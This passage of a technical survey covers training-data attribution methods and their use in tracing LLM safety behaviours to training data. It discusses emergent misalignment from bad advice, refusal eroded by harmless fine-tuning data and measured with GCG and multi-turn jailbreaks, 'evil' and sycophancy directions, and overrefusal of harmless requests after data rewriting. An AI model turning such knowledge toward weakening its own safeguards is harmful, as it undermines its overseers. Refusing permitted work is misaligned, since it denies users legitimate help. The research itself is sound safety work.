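If tied values share their average rank, the score is 0.95 for the influence estimates and 0.76 for the representer values. The representer values score lower mainly because they put the two copies together in first place, although the second copy adds little to the first. Input similarity alone gives every subset the same prediction, because every training input has a dot product of 1 with the query, so it cannot rank them.

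The exact effects of removing single examples also score 0.95. Even correct leave-one-out effects may not reach 1, because the test adds up the scores while real examples interact. The influence estimates are only half to three quarters as large as the exact effects but score just as well, because only the order of the sums counts. A high linear datamodeling score therefore doesn't confirm the size of any effect. It also concerns changes to half of the training set, which may have little to do with removing one example.

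#### Cost and noise

Bae and colleagues trained at least five models on each of 100 subsets, so each task required at least 500 models. They tested their own method, SOURCE, on regression, image classification and text classification. With scores from one trained model, SOURCE beat TracIn, TRAK, influence functions and representation similarity on every task. With scores averaged over ten models, it came first on every task except CIFAR-10. Its lead was clearest when training had stopped early or had used two datasets in succession, situations that influence functions handle poorly.

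Chance in training limits the score that any method can reach. Take the small CIFAR-10 classifier of Vary and colleagues, for which chance typically caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset. With R runs per subset, even perfect predictions of the expected output would have an ordinary correlation of only

1/√(1 + 3.43/R)

with the measured averages. This is 0.48 for one run and 0.77 for five. The limit for ranks should be similar. Published scores from different set-ups are therefore hard to compare unless the number of runs and the noise are also known.

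### When the random seed matters more than the example

Noise is a much greater problem for single examples. Suppose that leaving out a photograph raises the expected loss on a query by 0.01, while the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. The difference between two averages of k runs has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2/k). Reducing this to 0.005, half the size of the effect, takes 800 runs with the photograph and 800 without it.

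Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often such effects can be detected. They used training sets of 150 MNIST digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, small enough that they could remove each image in turn. For each pairing of a training image with a test image, they tested whether the average effect of removal differed from zero, using five late checkpoints from each of ten runs.

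| What varied between runs | Average p-value, MNIST | Average p-value, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Composition of the batches | 0.025 | 0.487 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5. The CIFAR-10 results therefore show little sign of single-image effects, though Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs with a consistent effect. They recommend trusting attribution scores only for such pairs.

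On MNIST with new initial parameters, no tested method's average scores correlated with the average effects of removal. Gradient cosines varied so little between runs that their average p-value was 0.003, far below that of the effects they were meant to predict, so a score can be consistent across seeds without being accurate.

#### The argument about fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that influence functions are fragile in deep networks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Basu's team attributed this to the non-convex loss, found larger models more fragile and recommended strong regularization. Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in 2022 that influence functions estimate a different quantity from the one leave-one-out retraining measures. They proposed another target, the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly how the model would change if one example counted for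 less while the parameters and the other predictions stayed close to their present values. Wei and colleagues object that this target is tailored to influence functions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor match with retraining: leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A method that predicts the average effect perfectly will still correlate weakly with the difference between two individual runs. Noise explains some of the failures, but not those that remain after averaging over enough runs.

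### Comparing distributions of trained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose to predict the whole distribution of results that a training procedure can produce. Let X be the output on a query when training uses all the data, and Y the output without a given example. Both vary from run to run. The influence of the example can then mean several things:

- Mean influence is E(X) − E(Y), the difference between the average outputs.
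- Variance influence is Var(Y) − Var(X), the amount by which removal makes the output less predictable.
- Wasserstein influence is the distance between the two distributions, based on how far the outputs would have to move to turn one into the other.

Suppose the antelope score of a photograph averages 2 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one training image is removed, the average is still 2, but the standard deviation rises to 1.5. The mean influence is zero, the variance influence is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2, and the Wasserstein influence is 1 if both distributions are normal. An ordinary leave-one-out score would not reveal this image's effect, although the model is much less reliable without it.

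Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case in a small regression problem. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein influence barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions far more uncertain. A different example had the largest mean influence. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal should reduce the variance of an output without changing its mean much, and retraining confirmed that it did. The linear datamodeling score compares averages, so finding such images can't improve a method's score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore suggest versions that use the variance or the Wasserstein distance.

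#### Influence functions without convexity

The distributional approach also gives a new derivation of influence functions. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every training step. Let r_t be the rate at which the parameters at step t change as the weight of example z falls. Differentiating the training step gives

r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t/b) g_z

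where H_t is the Hessian for the current batch of b examples and g_z is the gradient of the loss on z. The last term appears only when the batch contains z. The first term carries earlier effects forward and shrinks them in directions of high curvature.

A batch contains z with probability b/n, so the last term averages (η_t/n) g_z. Late in training, shrinkage and new contributions balance when H r = g_z/n, which gives

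r = (1/n) H⁻¹g_z

This is the parameter shift in Koh and Liang's formula, but the argument doesn't require a convex loss or a single minimum. Different runs may end in different minima, and the formula applies at each one. Adding the shift to the parameters of many trained models gives an approximate sample of the models that training without z would produce.

The proof still has demanding conditions: the learning rate must shrink at a suitable rate, training must converge to a local minimum, and the gradient of z must not point along directions in which the loss is flat at that minimum. The full result also contains a part of r in those flat directions that influence functions can't capture. In an experiment predicting concrete strength, this part hardly affected the predictions, and the correlation between unrolled differentiation and influence functions reached about 90% late in training.

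#### Training that stops early

Large models often stop training well before the balance is reached in every direction. SOURCE estimates the effect for a limited number of steps. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment with K steps at learning rate η, it replaces the factor 1/σ for a direction with curvature σ by

(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

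With η = 0.01 and K = 1,000, the factor is 0.1 for a curvature of 10, the same as in an influence function. For a curvature of 0.001, it is about 10 instead of the influence function's 1,000, because training is too short for the parameters to move far in that direction. Adding a damping constant of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, to each curvature has a similar effect. So besides being numerically convenient, damping can represent the limited length of training.

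### Choosing what to compare the score with

Retraining from scratch tests how a training procedure depends on its data. Someone who downloads a finished model often can't repeat the procedure and may care only about that model. For this case, Wei and colleagues propose further training as the reference:

score of z = average loss on q after further training without z − average loss on q after further training on all the data

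A finished model is seldom at an exact minimum, so further training changes it even when no example is left out. Subtracting the second term accounts for this change. The result measures how sensitive the current model is to z, not how much z contributed originally.

The two main kinds of gradient score, dot products and influence functions, both approximate this reference. Suppose further training minimizes a first-order approximation of the loss plus (λ/2)‖Δθ‖², a penalty on the change in parameters. Leaving out z then shifts the parameters by g_z/λ and changes the loss on the query by about g_q·g_z/λ, which is a gradient dot product. Adding the second-order term to the approximation of the loss gives an influence function with damping.

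Wei and colleagues tested these approximations on four sets of tabular data, the CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of film reviews, averaging over 100 random orders of the training data. They measured the cosine similarity between estimated and actual scores. First-order scores could be accurate at first but got worse with further training, while influence functions were steadier but less accurate. All the similarities were much lower for the photographs and film reviews than for the tabular data.

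Averaging more runs improved the match in every case, so some of the apparent error was noise in the reference. The right amount of further training is also unclear. With too little, the effect of one example may be too small to measure, and with too much, the result no longer describes the model being studied.

#### Leaving an example out of one step

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compare attribution scores with a narrower reference. They repeat the training run with the same batches but leave the example out of a single update, then measure the change in the final loss. This gives the effect of removing the example from that run if training uses every example once, but with several passes the example still appears in other updates.

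Their May 2026 study examines methods that follow an effect through the later training steps, as unrolled differentiation does. These methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but most current models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW that includes its running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model.

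| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain gradient descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
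| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, but the learning rate often mattered more. For the convolutional network at the highest rate, matching the optimizer raised the correlation sixfold, but only to 0.09. Most of the remaining error comes from the first-order approximation. Larger steps increase this error, and it accumulates until the end of training, so scores for early steps are less reliable than scores for late ones. Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual size of the error was 0.83 to 0.89, so it could help identify the scores that most need checking.

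### How far the methods agree

When retraining is too expensive, agreement between methods may look like a substitute. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, internal states of the model, separate embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets each, and compared the methods on 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models. They asked three questions about each pair of methods:

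- Do both treat the same documents as similar to each other (representational alignment)?
- Do they rank the documents in the same order for a given query (functional alignment)?
- Can the scores of one predict which of two documents the other ranks higher (predictability)?

Representational alignment was high within the gradient family and between the two embedding models, and low between most families. Functional alignment was weaker. Influence functions and plain gradient similarity had very similar representations, but the paper describes the correlation between their rankings as negligible. Prediction accuracy (0.5 is chance) was consistently above 0.75 only within families. Between families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with accuracy above 0.65.

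Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents even when their full rankings barely correlate. But their predictability test would give a perfect score to a method that ranked every document in exactly the opposite order, because the test fits a separate weight for each query and the weight can be negative. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero may mean that two methods agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others, and anyone looking for proponents needs to know which queries are reversed.

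Agreement between methods in the same family is weak evidence of accuracy because the methods share assumptions. Disagreement between families is more informative, because it means that a claim such as "these documents influenced the answer" may depend on the choice of method. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick the method that gives the result they want.

### What a score allows one to say

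The safest wording describes the quantity that the method estimates. Stronger claims require a test against the matching reference.

| Score | Claim it can support | Test of that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, or similarity of embeddings or hidden states | This training text resembles the query in this respect. | Comparison with human judgments of similarity |
| Gradient dot product at the final checkpoint | A small further step on this example would change the loss on the query in this direction. | One small training step |
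| Unrolled differentiation | Using this example at this step changed the final loss in this run by about this much. | Repeating the run without that use |
| Influence function | Giving this example slightly less weight would move a converged model in this direction. | Further training, or retraining with a slightly lower weight, averaged over seeds |
| Difference between models trained on random subsets | Including this example changes the average result of this training procedure at this subset size. | New subsets and new seeds |

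## Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training data

People who study language models often want to explain a tendency, such as giving dangerous advice, and not just a single answer. A tendency shows up in many answers and may come from thousands of training examples. Studies that trace one to its source mostly follow the same procedure:

1. Express the behaviour as a number that has a gradient.
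2. Choose query examples that show the behaviour.
3. Score every training example by its estimated influence on that number.
4. Read the examples at the top and bottom of the ranking.
5. Change the data, for instance by removing the top-ranked examples.
6. Retrain with several random seeds and measure the behaviour again.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 with randomly chosen examples, and with examples chosen by a simple classifier or a text search.

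### From a behaviour to a score

A count of harmful answers has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the count the same. The log-probability of an answer does change smoothly, so the behaviour can be written as

B(θ) = average over the query answers of w × log p(answer given the question, θ)

where w is the weight of each answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, wanted to know which training examples teach a model to decline unanswerable questions. They wrote 300 queries in which the answer declines, and gave all of them the same weight.

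In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) instead contrasted good and bad answers. They sampled ten answers to each question from the misbehaving model and had a second language model score them. Each answer's weight is the average score for that question minus the answer's own score, so worse-than-average answers get positive weights. For example, if three answers score 1, 8 and 9, the average is 6 and the weights are 5, −2 and −3. The weights add up to zero, so anything that all the answers' gradients have in common cancels out, such as the effect of writing in English or giving advice at all.

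The influence function for B has the same form as before:

influence of z on B ≈ −(1/n) ∇B·H⁻¹g_z

The minus sign is there because B rises with the probability of the answers, while g_z is the gradient of a loss. A positive score means that training on z makes the behaviour more likely.

Step 3 requires a score for each pair of a training example and a behaviour, which rules out self-influence. Self-influence also did poorly as a safety screen in Wang and colleagues' tests. Representer values depend on a query, but they divide the score of a single class or token, whereas a behaviour extends over whole answers. Counterfactual influence is the right quantity, but measuring it by leave-one-out retraining would take 70,800 fine-tuning runs (12 for each of 5,900 training examples). Computing one gradient per example takes only about as long as a single pass through the data.

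Step 3 therefore uses gradient estimates for scoring, and step 6 uses retraining to measure the counterfactual influence of large groups of examples instead of single ones.

#### Text search as a baseline

Text search can be hard to beat when the behaviour is recalling a fact. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained small models like GPT-2 on Wikipedia abstracts or literary texts, and traced sentences the models generated. Their method, DABGO, reverses the usual calculation. It trains one copy of the model for a few steps towards the generated text and another copy away from it, then compares the two copies' losses on every training example. This works because a gradient dot product is symmetric, so to first order, a step on z changes the loss on q as much as an equal step on q changes the loss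 on z. DABGO needs no gradients for the training examples, but each query requires two passes through the training data. It ranks examples by the absolute change in loss, so it doesn't distinguish proponents from opponents.

To test the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues took one training step on the top examples and measured the relative change in the probability of the generated text. For Wikipedia, the single example that the word-matching method BM25 ranked highest changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for DABGO's choice and 4% for TrackStar's. For literary texts, the top 20 examples from DABGO changed it by 471%, compared with 104% for BM25. Word matching suits facts, which often come from a passage with the same names in it, better than style, which is spread over many passages with few words in common. Berdoz and colleagues also retrained the model without the top-ranked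 examples. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss most, but this test covered only four literary queries.

### How far influence functions have scaled

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, using EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) covers OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method called LoRIF has been applied to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

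LoRIF saves storage by compressing each layer's gradient twice. It first uses random projections to shrink the gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix, which has 1,024 entries. It then approximates this matrix by the product of two vectors, u and v, with 32 entries each, so only 64 numbers remain. The dot product of two compressed gradients is

(u₁·u₂) × (v₁·v₂)

added up over the layers. Reddy and colleagues simplified the method by dropping the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the network. With eight H100 graphics processors, they computed gradients for all 939,343 examples of a fine-tuning dataset in about an hour.

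That speed also depended on using a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that anyone could score a million examples as quickly with a 70-billion-parameter model. Sindlinger and colleagues scored only a sample of their pretraining corpus and warn that the texts they left out could change their results. They also mention earlier findings that influence functions pick out more abstract patterns in larger models, which would make small models a poor guide to what large ones learn from their data.

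### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned on bad examples from a narrow domain. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In September 2026, Paulo and colleagues asked whether all the bad examples contribute equally to this effect.

They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They then asked the model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to careers, and collected ten answers to each. A second language model rated the answers from 0 to 9, and any answer below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of the answers were aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

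The study ranked the training examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them and retrained the model. It ran each experiment 12 times, once for each combination of four sets of initial parameters and three orders of the data. For comparison, it also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice as unsafe, so the ranking used the probability it gave to that label.

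| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

A change of five percentage points is small but probably not due to chance. With 440 answers per model, one misalignment rate has a sampling error of about 2.4 points, and the difference between two averages of 12 runs has an error of about 1 point. Variation between training runs adds to this. The gap was also larger for influence scores than for WildGuard in the results for automotive and educational advice. Ranking examples by gradient cosines at the final checkpoint worked almost as well as ranking them with EK-FAC, whereas the examples' loss and length predicted little.

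Removing examples has a limited effect because they are largely interchangeable. Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, produced as much misalignment as training on all of it. Removing the top fifth still leaves more than 4,700 examples, far more than are needed to produce that misalignment.

Differences between examples are clearer when the model trains on only a few of them. Paulo and colleagues split the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained on each separately. Training on the most influential group gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rates for the other groups mostly followed the ranking, so the scores are also informative about examples in the middle. WildGuard's ranking showed a similar but mostly weaker trend.

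Some examples may cause less general misbehaviour partly because they teach the narrow task of giving bad advice less well. After training on the least influential fifth, the share of bad answers to career questions fell from about 95% to just under 80%.

#### What the ranked examples look like

The top-ranked answers are often absurd. One tells a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to become a lead scientist at NASA. Another suggests explaining a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The lowest-ranked answers are merely unhelpful, such as one suggesting a beginners' Scrum course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

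The blatant wrongness of the advice in these lists only partly explains its influence on misalignment. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for properties such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence, so the ratings don't capture everything that affects the model's behaviour.

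The most influential examples also differ between models. For automotive advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for two seeds of the same model. For the other two kinds of advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from Qwen or Llama models still helped filter the data for OLMo, but less than OLMo's own scores did. The largest models in these comparisons had 14 billion parameters.

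#### When a simple classifier is better

EK-FAC's advantage over WildGuard depends on every training example being bad. In another test by Paulo and colleagues, half of the data was good advice, and WildGuard told good from bad almost perfectly. It ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one with a probability of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Filtering with either method changed the misalignment rate by about the same amount, with a slight advantage for EK-FAC.

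Influence functions did much worse in a similar test in July 2026. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| Method | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
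| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |

The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, and the judge reads and rates each training text. EK-FAC was barely better than random removal. It left 1,751 financial examples in the data, and experiments by Paulo and colleagues suggest that a few hundred can be enough to cause misalignment. But the number of remaining examples doesn't fully explain the misalignment rate, since the method based on activation shifts removed fewer financial examples than EK-FAC and still resulted in half the misalignment rate.

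When harmful examples are recognizable from their text, a judge is the better first choice, and a gradient ranking is worth computing only if it outperforms the judge. Gradients are more useful when all the texts look equally bad or when none of them looks bad.

### Loss of safety from ordinary fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning on harmless requests and answers can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Reddy and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which training on 100 harmless-looking examples, selected by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. In October 2026 they looked for such examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset.

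They first tested whether gradients can connect training data to harmful behaviour on a different subject. They took two models, a Mistral and a Qwen, that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with those of the models' harmful answers to ordinary questions. Given a random insecure program and a random secure one, the insecure program's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time for the Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for the Qwen model. Chance would give 50%.

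For Tulu 3, the queries were 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of requests with safe and unsafe answers. Reddy and colleagues grouped these answers into clusters, scored each training example by the similarity of its gradient to the cluster centres, and removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples. They then fine-tuned three small models on the remaining data, with three seeds each. The table shows the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

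| Model | All of Tulu 3 | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is the relative drop for Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. Filtering by gradients also beat random removal, and it gave the lowest success rates for a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the models mostly scored close to models trained on all the data. The judge, which had a perfect result on the financial advice, had little effect here because few texts in Tulu 3 look unsafe.

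The removed examples had some features in common:

- Mathematical solutions with Python error messages were more common among them, while clean symbolic reasoning mostly stayed in the dataset.
- The filter took out simple requests to write a Python function more often than problems about calculus or differential equations.
- It removed arithmetic told as a story more often than problems with explicit algebra.
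- It removed English conversations at a higher rate than those in other major languages.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may teach a model to comply immediately, but they describe these patterns as "suggestive rather than established". Length alone doesn't explain which examples were removed, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of eleven major parts of the dataset.

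The format of the answers might explain some of it. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* found that format can dominate gradient similarity. The unsafe answers are conversational prose, so their gradients may resemble those of other plain prose, including arithmetic stories, whether or not such texts affect safety. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers should reduce this problem, but an earlier method that does so protected the models less well. Retraining could show separately whether each feature affects safety. Reddy and colleagues propose removing only the solutions with Python errors and checking whether attacks then succeed less often.

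The gradients came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo. This can be reconciled with the finding that each model has its own most influential examples if the same broad kinds of data are influential across models but the ranking of similar examples differs. That would fit the datasets, since Tulu 3 contains many kinds of data and the career advice is all of one kind.

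### Concept Influence: replacing the query's loss with a direction

Query examples contain details unrelated to the behaviour. The loss on an answer is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its gradient also reflects names, topics and stock phrases. *Concept Influence* (February 2026), by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, measures something narrower than the loss.

The activations of a layer are the numbers that it passes on to the next one. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, for example by training a linear probe to recognize the trait. Let v be such a direction and a(x) the activations for a query text x. The strength of the trait is then v·a(x), and up to sign and a constant factor, the Concept Influence of a training example z is

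∇(v·a(x))·H⁻¹g_z

This is an influence function that uses the gradient of the trait instead of that of the query's loss. Words in the query that don't affect the trait should then matter less, but they can still have some effect because the whole text determines the query's activations and how they depend on the parameters.

Kowal and colleagues illustrate the difference between standard influence functions and Concept Influence with a misaligned model's answer to a question about revenge. The answer recommends a weapon and mentions identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. They grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into interpretable parts. The most influential features concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under standard influence functions, and slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept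 Influence. This is one example, but when they removed groups of data and retrained the model, the "evil" trait also changed more if the groups had been chosen by Concept Influence.

The main experiments used four datasets, which covered extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty mathematics. Half of each dataset was misaligned and the rest harmless. Kowal and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples, retrained Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, and found that Concept Influence beat standard influence functions on every dataset, for both "evil" and sycophancy. The paper's abstract describes the performance only as "comparable".

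#### Faster approximations

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as standard influence functions, but it can be simplified in stages:

1. Leave out the inverse Hessian.
2. Ignore how the activations depend on the parameters. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the model's own answer to the same request. This score is called Projection Difference.
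4. Drop the model's own answer. The score is then v·a(z), the strength of the trait in the training example. This is the Vector Filter.

For 1,000 examples, the Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142, and Concept Influence 1,170, not counting the time to prepare the Hessian. The Vector Filter measures similarity, so it gives a high score to an answer the model would have produced anyway, although training on that answer would change little. It also failed to find the harmful examples in the faulty mathematics. Those examples don't look evil, but training on them can make a model behave in evil ways.

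The simplest method, the Vector Filter, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, but also raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% of examples that the Vector Filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Toxic conversations are obviously harmful, which again favours a method based on the text's content.

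### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Influence scores predict the effect of small changes in weight, and Luo and colleagues tested in September 2026 whether the predictions also hold for larger changes. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four models by influence on declining to answer, which they call abstention, and selected 2.5% of the data from the top of the ranking, 2.5% from the bottom and 2.5% at random. They then changed the selected examples in one of three ways and retrained, always with the data in the same order:

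- Deletion gives the examples a weight of 0.
- Upweighting gives them a weight of 2.
- Rewriting keeps the requests but replaces the answers, either with ones that decline or with ones that don't.

Deleting or upweighting data had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the data moved the behaviour in the intended direction for all four models. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after training on the rewritten data.

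| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Training on more refusals should make any model refuse more, so the comparison with random examples matters most. New answers made much more difference on requests chosen by influence scores than on random ones. In tests on OLMo 2 1B, influence scores were also better for choosing these requests than TRAK, gradient similarity or a linear probe. However, OLMo 2 7B also declined more questions that it should have answered. Its precision, the share of its refusals that were justified, fell from 77% to 71% or 68%.

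The influence formula helps explain why the interventions differ so much. Deleting an example removes the influence of its old answer. Rewriting also adds the influence of the new one:

effect of rewriting ≈ influence of the new answer − influence of the old answer

Suppose an old answer has an influence of 0.1 on abstention and a new answer that declines has an influence of 2. Deleting the old answer changes the behaviour by −0.1, and replacing it with the new one changes the behaviour by 1.9. If the old answer's influence is −0.1 instead, the changes are 0.1 and 2.1. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking then has nearly the same effect, much as in the table. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with the new answers in place, the examples from the bottom of the ranking changed sign.

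The success of rewriting therefore doesn't confirm the original scores. The sign of a score hardly matters for rewriting, and in the tests on OLMo 2 1B, ranking by absolute influence worked almost as well as ranking by signed influence. The scores identified requests closely connected to the behaviour, but they did not reliably predict the effect of deleting the examples or counting them twice.

Refusal of harmful requests followed a similar pattern in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, where a higher score means safer answers, the original model scored 0.841. Deleting or upweighting examples left the score between 0.806 and 0.863, and the highest value came from upweighting examples that should have weakened refusals. Rewriting the top-ranked examples with compliant answers lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. But on another test of harmful requests, rewriting random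 examples lowered the score almost as much (to 0.346) as rewriting the top-ranked ones (to 0.334). Rewriting the same top-ranked examples with refusals made the model safer on most tests, but also made it refuse many harmless requests.

Paulo and colleagues got better results from deletion, probably because they removed a share eight times as large from a dataset in which every example taught the behaviour. Luo and colleagues deleted a small part of a general dataset, and the rest may have contained enough similar examples to make up for the deleted ones.

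### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

Even large deletions sometimes fail to change a model's behaviour. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples of general data and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the data with EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language model judge, and removed the top 10% or 25%. For almost every behaviour, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the texts combine "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings are valid.

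Rosser and Lee also removed all the bold markers from the training texts, but the model used bold type just as often. They found that training on programming problems alone brought out most of the habits, though some less strongly.

Their explanation is that most of these habits were already in the model before fine-tuning. OLMo 3 had seen instruction data in an earlier training stage, and almost any further training on conversations or tasks may lead it to act as the kind of assistant it had learned about. If so, no small set of fine-tuning examples is responsible, and ranking the fine-tuning data can't reveal the source, which is in a different dataset.

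Refusal was the exception. Training on programming problems did not increase it, removing the top-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the programming problems restored it. Comparing the original model with versions fine-tuned on a given dataset and on unrelated data can therefore show whether a behaviour is worth tracing to that dataset before anyone computes an influence score.
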